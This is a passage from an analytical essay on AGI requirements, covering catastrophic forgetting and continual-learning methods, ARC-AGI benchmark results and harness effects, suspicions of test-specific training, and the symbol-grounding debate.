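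Backward transfer isn't enough to judge whether a system keeps what it learns, because a system that learns nothing has nothing to forget and scores zero, which looks acceptable. Because backward transfer is an average, progress on one skill can also hide the loss of another. A better test would set a pass mark for every skill at the end and a limit on how far any skill may fall. The limit can't be zero, since people forget too. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the Transformer newsletter, gives the example of its writer, who passed calculus 12 years ago and expects to fail it today. Testing people who take the same lessons as the system could show how much forgetting is normal.

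The system may use notes, provided that it writes them and finds them again by itself.

### Why new lessons damage old knowledge

More than 35 years ago, researchers noticed that training a small neural network on something new could make it suddenly lose what it had learned before. They call this *catastrophic forgetting*. A network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how it happens. Given inputs x₁ and x₂, it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

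1. Earlier training on the input (1, 1), with the correct answer 2, has left both weights at 1. The network answers 1 + 1 = 2.
2. A developer now trains it on the input (1, 0), with the correct answer 3. The network answers 1, which is too low.
3. The training algorithm adjusts whichever weights contributed to the error. Because x₂ is 0, only w₁ contributed, so the algorithm raises it from 1 to 3.
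4. The new answer is now right. But the old input also depends on w₁, and the network now answers 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

The network could have learned both lessons, because the weights 3 and −1 give the right answer each time. The algorithm didn't find them because the old example was no longer in the training data, so the error it was reducing didn't include the network's new mistake on that example. A language model has billions of weights, and many of them help answer any given question, so a new lesson can disturb a great deal of unrelated knowledge.

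IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the usual remedies into three families. *Replay* mixes old examples into the new training, which in the small network would lead to the weights 3 and −1. *Regularisation* limits changes to weights that matter for earlier skills, but if the limit stops w₁ from changing at all, the network can never learn the new answer. The third family adds capacity for each new skill.

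The brain seems to combine two systems. According to the newsletter Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. H.M. had lost much of his hippocampus. Transformer concludes that language models can't learn continually without something that does the job of the hippocampus. That may be right, but it needn't be part of the network. A file of notes also stores new material quickly and keeps it separate from the old.

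Overwriting may not be the whole explanation either. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small version of the Qwen3 language model 20 invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the model about the first 19. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when each lesson had repeated the same statement in two formats, and 46% when each lesson had used 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences of the fact.

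In a further experiment, they taught the model one fact and then ten others, and repeated this for 24 starting facts. Using varied examples to teach the ten later facts raised accuracy on the starting fact by about 38 percentage points, while using them to teach the starting fact itself made no clear difference.

Models also retained traces of forgotten facts. In 54 cases, a model that had learned from repeated statements failed every question about a fact but still assigned the statement of that fact a higher probability than before the lesson. The median share of the original increase in log probability that remained was 69%. So at least some of the knowledge remained in a form the model couldn't use. Better lessons might recover more of it without any change to the network's design.

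Even 46% is poor, though. When O'Neill and colleagues put the fact in the prompt, the original model got 91%, under more lenient marking. But most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned, and the largest model they tried had only eight billion weights.

### Six routes

Developers have at least six ways to make a skill last, and only one of them clearly calls for a new network design:

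| Route | Where the skill is kept | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | In a record that the model rereads | Scaffolding, helped by training on longer texts |
| Notes and retrieval | In files or a database outside the model | Scaffolding |
| Periodic retraining | In the weights, from the next release | More training, or new data and objectives |
| Small added sets of weights | In a few extra weights for each skill or customer | New training, with a minor addition to the network |
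| Updates during use | In the weights, straight away | Weights that keep changing |
| Built-in memory | In a part of the network that learns as it reads | A new network design |

### Rereading everything

The simplest method is to keep the whole history in the context window. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps. In one of its six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so remembering the layout helps. Halfway through, the benchmark renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

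To separate learning from general ability, they run each system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every question. The normalised gain is

gain = (r_history − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

where each r is an average score and r_max is the highest one possible. A system that averages 0.40 afresh and 0.55 with its history, out of 1, has made 0.15 / 0.60 = 25% of the possible improvement.

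The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, did about that well, with a gain of 25.4%. It quickly learned to forecast furniture sales and steadily built a map of radio transmitters that kept going silent. It gained very little at poker, at fixing a shared codebase or at estimating survival from a series of medical studies. Systems often kept a mistaken early belief about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

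Without human results, it's hard to tell whether a gain of 25% is a failure, because it may be that no person could come near the maximum. Snorkel AI's leaderboard page, *Continual Learning Bench*, says a human baseline is in progress for some of the tasks. The tasks were also short, with 12 to 120 problems each, so they don't test whether what a system learns lasts for weeks.

Over weeks, a full record outgrows the context window. An assistant that reads and writes 50,000 tokens each working day fills a million-token window in four weeks, two weeks before the test in the requirement. It also has to process a longer record each day. A bigger window would postpone the problem, which may be enough for a short job.

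### Taking notes

Notes take up less room than a full record, but the system has to decide what to write down. When Asawa and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a notepad instead of its full history, its gain fell from 25.4% to 18.2%. With ACE, a method in which the model keeps a playbook of lessons, GPT-5.4 gained only 8.6% and cost twice as much to run as Sonnet with its full history.

They conclude that plain history beats systems designed to manage memory, but their results don't quite support so broad a claim. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 20.2% with Mem0, which stores memories and retrieves the ten most relevant ones at each step. In the version of the results that Snorkel AI displays, Mem0 is ahead by 22.4% to 18.9%. So a selection of memories can work as well as the full history if the system selects well.

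Better notes can make a large difference to a model whose weights stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave one such model, Mistral Large, four attempts at each of 97 tasks. It solved 13 tasks at least once without notes, 16 with notes from its own experience, and 32 when it could also learn from instructions. With notes built by Anthropic's Sonnet model, it solved 51. Since the same model read the notes each time, writing them seems to have been the bottleneck. But consistency stayed low. Mistral Large solved only three tasks in all four attempts, with or without its own notes, and nine with Sonnet's. A skill that appears in one attempt out of four hardly meets the requirement that learning last.

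Systems can also forget without any change to their weights. GEPA, one method in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, keeps rewriting a model's instructions to improve its results on the current subject. It raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that improvement vanished once GEPA rewrote the instructions to suit biology. Keeping a separate instruction file for each subject would prevent this, but the system would then have to recognise which file it needs, which gets difficult when a problem combines two subjects.

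Notes worked better when the lessons stayed relevant. In the same comparison, a larger Qwen model used a playbook for sequences of steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. The playbook raised the model's success on three-step sequences from 32.4% to 46.5%, but the model still nearly always failed on ten-step sequences.

### Retraining and added weights

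Commercial models mostly gain new knowledge through retraining. Developers collect recent material, train the model on it, test the result and release a new version. The hard part is doing this repeatedly without damaging the model.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* trained an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model on tool use, financial questions and biology, in that order, with 500 examples of each. Of the eight methods tested, only self-distillation left the model at or above its starting level in all three subjects. Self-distillation trains the model on the new subject while pulling its answers towards those of its previous version.

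The same pull does harm when the old answers are out of date. The researchers also taught the model facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and tested it on facts that hadn't. Under self-distillation, its score on the *unchanged* facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. They call the failure to revise outdated knowledge "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, worked better with the changes, though it averaged only 1.6 points above the untrained model. It did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where a good prediction often turns out wrong by chance. These results all come from one small model, so the ranking of methods may not hold for larger ones.

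Retraining is also slow, and every user gets the same retrained model. Someone who teaches a model a new procedure has to wait for the next release before the model retains it. The developer probably shouldn't train one firm's invoicing rules into a model that the firm's competitors also use.

Small added sets of weights get around this. The most common kind, called LoRA, leaves a large table of weights W untouched and learns two thin tables, B and A. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the network then uses

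W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain only 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. A developer could therefore keep a separate B and A for every customer.

O'Neill and colleagues used LoRA for most of their lessons, but they merged each set of LoRA weights into the main weights before teaching the next fact. They also tried keeping the sets separate and training each to use different input features from the earlier ones. This reduced the overlap between lessons but didn't cure forgetting. Accuracy on questions that required using a fact was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to show a benefit.

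A method called Cartridges goes further by leaving the original model's weights unchanged and learning a self-contained component for each subject. But a system also needs to build on what it has learned. In the test with tool use, finance and biology, the method's results stayed flat or declined.

### Learning while in use

A model can adjust its weights while it reads. One such method, In-place TTT ("test-time training"), changes some of the weights for each input and resets them before the next. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that the method learned little and forgot little. That is unsurprising given the reset, so the result is weak evidence about updates that are kept.

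*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of lasting updates in deployment is "loss of certification", not the computing they require. Benchmark results, safety reviews and software tests apply to one particular set of weights, so an update makes them out of date. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same, although one of the eight steps in its argument is still open. Gabe Goodhart, an AI engineer at IBM, warns in the IBM article that a model that keeps learning might behave differently for different users, which would make it less secure and less consistent.

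Notes have this problem too, since a system with six weeks of notes is not quite the system that the reviewers tested. But a person can read the notes and delete a bad one. The traces that O'Neill and colleagues found suggest that it may be hard to confirm that something is gone from a model's weights.

Google has changed the network itself. Its Titans designs include a memory module that keeps learning as the model reads. Nested Learning, which Google Research described in late 2025, extends this idea by having parts of the model learn at different speeds. Fast parts handle the immediate text, slower ones pick up stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. This resembles the division of labour between the hippocampus and the neocortex.

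Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer and scored higher on common-sense questions, according to IBM. Hope and Titans also beat some rival designs at finding a detail hidden in a long text. None of these tests requires a model to learn a skill, do other work and still have the skill weeks later. Goodhart, who likes the approach, says the results don't solve forgetting.

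### Whether the skill has to be in the weights

Bakshi accepts that many deployed systems can save information in one session and use it in another. He says this doesn't satisfy his constraint, because the information sits in an external store and the model never changes. He wants new evidence to change the model's weights, so a system that relies on stored notes fails by definition, even if it remembers everything perfectly.

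That is a structural requirement, and Bakshi doesn't give the argument it needs. He defines general intelligence in terms of acquiring and using skills, so if a system with notes did as well as a system with changing weights on every new task, there would be no reason under his definition to fail it. He is fairly cautious here, since this is one of the entries he calls only candidates.

The essay *Continual Learning* gives a better reason to be dissatisfied with notes, which is that storing an experience is different from learning from it. A household robot that records which plants it watered last week has stored something. Learning would mean, for example, noticing after two months that plants near the radiator dry out faster, and then checking a new plant there sooner. But that is also a difference in behaviour. An examiner can put a new plant by the radiator and see whether the robot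 checks it sooner, and it doesn't matter whether the robot wrote the rule in a file.

Notes might not support some other behaviours. A gardener may recognise a sick plant by its look without being able to say what gives it away, so she couldn't write the skill down. A claims clerk who has heard about a new kind of fraud may notice it in a case where she wasn't looking for it, while a system with notes would have to think to search its notes for it. If these abilities matter, examiners should test for them directly. The tests might show that changing weights is the only practical way to pass.

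So far, storing knowledge in a model's weights has shown no clear advantage for using it flexibly, and evidently doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, models trained on repetitions of one statement could often state a fact but not apply it. They scored 26 to 28 points higher when merely stating the fact earned credit than when the right answer was required. Training on varied examples cut the difference to three or four points.

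The other positions are less specific about where memory must be stored. Khoja and Hiscott say that a dedicated solution is essential, "perhaps" through lasting changes to the weights, and that one standard breakthrough may be enough. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has named long-term memory among the abilities still missing from AI, but he also suggested that AGI was probably three to five years away, so he evidently didn't expect the gap to cause a long delay.

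In August 2025, Dario Amodei suggested training models specifically to learn from their context, which would be a new training objective, or updating the weights during the context. He described both as close to existing ideas, and Transformer quotes him as saying that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems". Dwarkesh Patel had called it a "huge huge problem" and didn't expect a solution within the next few years.

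Some of this disagreement is about how quickly research will advance, but part of it would remain even if everyone had the same test results. If an agent resumed a project after six weeks by reading a good set of notes, someone who wants the skill to last would say the problem is solved, while someone who wants it stored in the weights would say that nobody has started on it.

### Which kind of change is needed

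Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The experiments above fall well short of that, though they may understate what the newest models can do. In late November 2026, the leaderboard at Snorkel AI still had no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, while other leaderboards on the same site included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Laboratories may also have unpublished methods.

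*Continual Learning* argues that nobody can forecast AGI without measurable progress on this ability. Progress can now be measured, but one round of results is too little to show a trend. That justifies wide error bars, but it doesn't show that the solution is far away. Success on the pronoun problems, for example, came suddenly.

More training of the same kind won't by itself make fixed weights retain anything. It could produce models that take better notes, but that isn't guaranteed. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, the larger Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with full histories, less than Sonnet's 25.4%, though the margins of error overlap.

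New training data and objectives look more promising. Varied lessons reduced forgetting from almost total to partial, and developers could reward models for writing notes that still help weeks later or for dropping outdated beliefs. Combined with scaffolding, this is probably the shortest route to meeting the behavioural requirement for facts and procedures that a system can put into words and keep in notes.

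Weights that keep changing may well be necessary for skills that are hard to describe, or for experience too extensive to search. They are certainly necessary if the requirement specifies them, as Bakshi's does. But even his version doesn't require a new network design. O'Neill and colleagues updated ordinary transformers 20 times in a row, and those models needed a training method that did less damage. Titans and Hope might turn out to be the better way to keep updating weights, but nobody has yet shown that an ordinary network can't do it.

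## Unfamiliar problems and learning from few examples

A system that retains everything it learns may still need far too many examples to learn it. The top tier of the worked list therefore includes solving unfamiliar problems and learning from few examples, alongside lasting memory. François Chollet's ARC puzzles test both abilities at once, because the solver gets only a few examples of a rule it hasn't met before. Critics have cited low ARC scores as evidence that AGI needs a new architecture, so later scores help test that kind of argument.

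### Counting the lessons

Suppose two people pass the same Italian exam, one after three months of study and the other after five years. The first seems better at learning languages. But if she grew up speaking Spanish, she had a head start, and a fair comparison has to allow for it. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence makes both corrections. Without its weights and averages, it amounts to

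efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are what the system knows before it starts, and *experience* is what it sees while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the tasks it can do afterwards differ from anything it has seen. Nobody can calculate the full version exactly, for the same reason as with Legg and Hutter's formula.

On this definition, a high score means little until we know what went into it. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (Ingram and Merritt, 2025) summarises Chollet's complaint that developers had been "buying skill" with huge datasets and computing power.

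Some sceptics conclude that a fixed set of skills, however large, isn't general intelligence. Their example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It studied 971,000 human games and then, by one sceptic's count, played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. That is 2,400 times as much practice as a 25-year-old professional would have had by playing every hour since birth. Some top players suspected that opponents who played AlphaStar often enough learned to beat it, while AlphaStar couldn't learn about them because its training was over.

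The argument applies less well to language models. Their weights are also fixed, but they can learn from what is in the context window, and ARC measures how well they do it.

### Joining the corners

An ARC puzzle uses small grids of coloured cells. The solver typically gets two to five pairs of grids, each with a "before" and an "after", and then a new "before" for which it has to produce the "after". Here is an invented example:

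1. In the first pair, a black grid of five by five cells has a blue cell at each end of its middle row. In the "after" grid, the three cells between them are red.
2. In the second pair, the blue cells are at the top and bottom of a column. Again the three cells between them turn red.
3. The test grid is ten by ten, with blue cells in the top left, top right and bottom right corners.

Most people would probably draw a red line along the top and another down the right-hand side, which changes 16 cells. The first pair also fits the rule "fill the row with red", but the second pair rules that out. Neither pair has three blue cells or a ten-by-ten grid, so the solver has to work out that the number of blue cells and the size of the grid don't matter.

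The examples don't strictly rule out also drawing a diagonal line between the other two corners. A solver who leaves it out relies on a sense of what counts as the same pattern. Chollet tries to limit such assumptions to *core knowledge*, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which he believes people have more or less from birth. This keeps the priors roughly equal, and the small number of examples limits experience.

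The answer must also be exact. In this puzzle, a program that returned the test grid unchanged would get 84 of the 100 cells right but receive no credit.

### From grids to games

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It has published three versions of the test so far.

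*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports human results on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the original, now called ARC-AGI-1, and between them solved every one. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but is much harder for AI systems. Two to ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. So people can solve every puzzle, though a typical person might not solve them all.

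ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to reach it. The score for each level depends on how many actions the system takes:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

Here a is the number of actions the system takes and h is the number a human takes. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking does not add to a.

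The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that h, the human action count, came from the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%. Someone could finish every level and still score 48% by taking 44% more actions than the second-best player. The estimate conflicts with the newsletter writer Alberto's view, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that people reliably score above 90%.

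### Low scores that didn't last

The ARC-AGI-3 scores below come from ARC Prize's standard harness:

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 3.0% |
| | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| | By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
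| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figure is from a later rescoring, and the best score announced at launch was 0.37%. ARC Prize now describes h as the median among the players who completed a level, which is easier to match than the second-best player. This change in h can't explain much of the rise, because the formula squares h, and h would have to be about 11 times larger to turn 0.50% into 62.7%.

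ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from almost nothing to over 90% in 14 months. The laboratories haven't said what they changed in their networks, so outsiders can't rule out a new design. But o3's score of 3.0% was clearly poor evidence that reasoning models would need one.

Bakshi made a similar mistake in a July 2026 paper, which used ARC-AGI-2 scores of about 24% as evidence that gains in one area don't carry over to others. The program that won the 2025 competition scored 24% and cost 20 cents a puzzle. When ARC Prize announced that result, Opus 4.5 had already scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and by July 2026 the best models were above 90%.

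His claim could still be true, because the new scores might come from training on similar puzzles. But if low ARC scores count as evidence that gains don't carry over, high scores should count as evidence that they do, unless he says in advance what would make a high score misleading.

### A ceiling in a very small network

Ingram and Merritt, two independent researchers, make the most direct case for an architectural limit. They attribute the failure of standard transformers on ARC to their fixed number of layers rather than to scale or data. They think this design is badly suited to puzzles that need repeated steps or a search through many arrangements.

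One study used re-arc, a set of programs that generate unlimited new examples of the 400 ARC training puzzles. The researchers examined the programs to sort the puzzles into nine categories, and rated how well each category suits a transformer. They then fine-tuned a transformer with 1.7 million weights separately on each of 302 puzzles, using 400 examples per puzzle. On 210 of the puzzles, it got more than 80% of the cells right but fewer than 10% of the complete grids. They call this the "Compositional Gap", meaning that the network learns local patterns but can't put them together.

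The gap between per-cell and whole-grid accuracy is less revealing than it sounds, because returning the corner puzzle unchanged already gets 84% of the cells right. Even a network that gets 97% of cells right would complete a 100-cell grid only about 5% of the time (0.97^100) if its errors were independent. Errors aren't independent in practice, but a large gap between the two scores needs no special explanation.

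Ingram and Merritt have better evidence from ViTARC, an earlier project that trained a separate transformer for each of 400 puzzles, using up to a million examples per puzzle. On average, the networks solved 51.9% of examples in the categories least suited to transformers and 77.7% in the most suited. On one puzzle about packing shapes, the network scored zero. Ingram and Merritt call this "definitive evidence" of an architectural ceiling. A shortage of examples seems an unlikely cause, but the training method could still be the cause. The networks also solved about half the examples in the least suited categories, so those categories as a whole aren't out of reach for transformers.

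The study's main limitation is the small size of its network. GPT-3 had about 100,000 times as many weights, and later models can write out intermediate steps, which gets around the limit on layers. The study's network solved only 2.34% of generated grids and 0.34% of ARC-AGI-2, so it's hard to tell which of its many weaknesses caused the failures.

They also acknowledge that someone who wrote different generating programs might end up with different categories. The study does support the narrower claim that small transformers have more trouble with some kinds of puzzle than others. Ingram and Merritt suggest that recurrent networks, which reuse the same layers, do better because they can repeat a step. That may be right for small networks, but it doesn't show that large ones need recurrence.

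### What the harness keeps

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around it. These are its scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
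| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, only the model's visible notes carry forward, so the model has to select what to write in them. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off (OpenAI calls this *compaction*).

In July, OpenAI had complained about the harness then in use, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

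Retained reasoning can't be the whole explanation for Astra, though. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter run presumably had little private reasoning to keep, so much of the benefit must come from how the adapter handles the rest of the history. Oddly, Astra also did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it put more of its working in the notes, which the harness kept.

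The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, unlike scaffolding that a person writes for a particular game. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, whose writer had done much of the learning, and zero on an unfamiliar game.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This seems the right rule for a behavioural requirement, because a person who takes the test keeps her train of thought, and Astra's customers can use the same settings for other work. So the 99.9% score measures what the whole system can do, while the 62.7% score measures the model under conditions that are the same for every company.

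ARC Prize reports results both under the standard conditions and with the adapter. It believes a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions, and uses the adapter results to show separately how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it.

People often compare scores from different harnesses. The comparison that spread in September, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, made this mistake. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

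### Astra against 500 people

ARC-AGI-3 is one of the few tests of learning that compare how much experience people and models need, rather than just their final scores. Before the launch, about 500 members of the public played the games, and ARC Prize recorded how many actions they took. In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so players who got stuck don't raise it.

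ARC Prize had expected this to keep separating people from AI, because it thought even a successful system would have to explore more than people do. It found instead that leading models tend either not to understand a game or, once they do, to play it about as efficiently as people. Astra kept compact, algebra-like notes on where things were and which moves should follow. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

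A system can match humans in the number of actions it takes and still cost more. ARC-AGI-3 launched with 135 games, 25 of them public, so a run on the semi-private games covers at most 110. The run at maximum effort in the adapter cost $17,332, or at least $157 a game. The human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it. The system's cost affects whether it is worth using, but not whether it can learn, and prices may fall.

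The larger omission is what Astra learned before the first game. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words. A person reading 200 words a minute for 12 hours a day would read about a billion words in 20 years, so GPT-3 was trained on at least 200 times as much text. In Chollet's formula, this training has to count as either priors or experience, and either way it reduces the model's efficiency. People also inherit priors from evolution, and nobody knows how to measure those on the same scale.

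How much a system's earlier reading matters depends on what the requirement is for. An employer who wants a system to learn an unfamiliar procedure from a few cases needn't care how much it read beforehand. But someone who doubts that AI can master fields with little written material should care a great deal, because the earlier reading might be what lets the system learn from a few cases.

### Practising for the test

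The sceptics' most damaging suggestion is that the new models have practised for the test. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic could have paid people to label good moves and recoveries from mistakes in similar games, then rewarded the model for exploring and correcting itself. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and there is no evidence that it trained on the actual games, though it wouldn't need them to practise for the test. For the older grid puzzles, developers can easily generate endless practice examples with the programs in re-arc.

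Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, Witness, gives this suspicion some support. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules less familiarly, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with Anthropic having trained Opus 5 on that genre of game, though he can't tell from his results what data Anthropic used. Two games are also very little evidence, and the test provides no evidence about Astra.

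Learning can still be genuine after practice on similar problems. A person who has played hundreds of puzzle games also picks up a new one quickly. But the requirement covers any domain. If every kind of unfamiliar problem needs its own practice programme, the developers have to know in advance what the system will face, so the problems are not unfamiliar.

Sceptics can also point out that models scored near zero on each new version of the test when it came out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same summer, so what it had learned about inferring rules from grids helped it little in the games. The harness accounts for some of that gap, but even with OpenAI's settings Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, where scores tend to be higher.

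However, ARC Prize looks for tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard, so scores on new versions start near zero partly by design. The difficulty of finding such tasks would be more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 sixteen months after that benchmark's competition began. Reaching 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 took about six months, if we count the adapter. For the next generation, ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Most people can't do either on request. If ARC Prize can no longer find short puzzles that ordinary people solve and the best models don't, sceptics will have lost one of their best arguments.

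### Examples that are never wrong

Astra has met the requirement for one kind of unfamiliar problem. It can work out the rules and goal of a small game that nobody has explained to it, with no more trial and error than people need. It does this reliably only with software that preserves its history, but the same software works for every game.

ARC Prize considers this meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have a narrow format and fixed goals and mechanics, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. One clear observation can therefore be enough to establish how a rule works.

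In most domains, a system has to learn from a few examples without fully trusting any of them. A doctor who has seen three patients with a rare disease can't assume that the fourth will respond in the same way, and one of the three may have been misdiagnosed. The ARC tests don't measure this kind of learning, so a high score doesn't show whether a system can do it.

To test whether models can learn an unfamiliar subject from a few examples, examiners could invent a disease and give people and models the same five case histories, one of them misdiagnosed, before asking about new patients. They would also need to repeat the test with an invented machine fault, an invented tax system and other unannounced subjects, using models whose developers had never seen the format. If a model matched people on all of these at the first attempt, practice would be a poor explanation for its success.

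## Perceiving and acting in the physical world

A model would learn about an invented disease or tax system through text, but much of what people learn is about things they can see, hold and drop. Requirement lists often merge three abilities here that can exist separately. *Grounding* connects the word "glass" to actual glasses. *Physical prediction* is working out that a glass near the edge of a table will fall if a cat pushes it. *Body control* is being able to pick the glass up. A person paralysed from the neck down has the first two abilities without the third, while a factory arm on a fixed path can move glasses without connecting the word to them or predicting what happens if it drops one.

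### Words and the things they stand for

In 1990, Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Someone who already speaks English might eventually work it out, as codebreakers do, by drawing on her first language and her knowledge of the world. Someone with no first language couldn't even start, and Harnad thought that a program which only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

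Harnad's remedy was to attach a few basic words to categories that the learner can pick out with its senses, and let it learn the other words from descriptions. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, and hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify her first zebra on sight. Harnad and his colleagues later analysed dictionaries as networks of definitions and found that about 1% of the words would be enough to define all the others. So even on his view, nearly the whole vocabulary can come from text once a small part of it is grounded.

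In 2024 he applied the argument to ChatGPT. He wrote that it lacks direct grounding through senses and movement, so its words have meaning only for the people who read them. He was surprised by how well it does anyway. One of his suggestions was that language on such a huge scale may come to resemble the things it describes, which would partly make up for the missing grounding.

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann replied the same year that the problem doesn't arise for language models. He traces it to the theory that the mind is a computer running on an inner language, whose symbols have to get their meaning from somewhere. Language models work with English words, which already have meaning because a community has norms for using them. On his account, the problem returns only if we assume the model has a private inner language, or accept a theory of meaning he considers mistaken.

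Gubelmann's reply seems right about where words get their meaning, but using words correctly can still require connecting them to things. The norms for "zebra" include what to say when one is in front of you. Someone who points at a cow and calls it a zebra breaks those norms, however well she writes about zebras.

The dispute is hard to settle by observation. Harnad's own test requires a robot that can do everything a person can do with the objects it talks about. A system without a body fails automatically, so the test only restates his requirement. Harnad could still call such a system's words ungrounded even if it answered every question about zebras correctly, including questions about photographs. If it confused zebras with cows, Gubelmann could attribute the mistake to poor vision. Grounding in Harnad's sense is therefore a structural requirement that no behavioural test can enforce.

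A narrower, testable version requires the system to use words correctly for things it perceives, including things it knows only from a description. An examiner could describe an invented tool in writing and ask the system to find it in a photograph of a cluttered workshop.

This kind of test could expose a weakness in current vision-language models, which are language models that also take images. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on more than 3,300 numerical questions about videos and found that they relied more on what they had memorised in training than on the video and text they were given. An examiner can check for this by playing a video of a rolling ball at half speed. If the model's estimate of the ball's speed stays the same, the model isn't measuring it from the video.

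### Is this video possible?

The best-known test of physical prediction borrows a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that surprise them. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, a benchmark from Meta, made 1,416 short videos with a game engine. Half of them show something impossible. The videos test four principles:

- *Permanence*: objects continue to exist when nobody can see them.
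- *Immutability*: they keep their shape and structure.
- *Continuity*: they move smoothly, without jumping from place to place.
- *Solidity*: they don't pass through each other.

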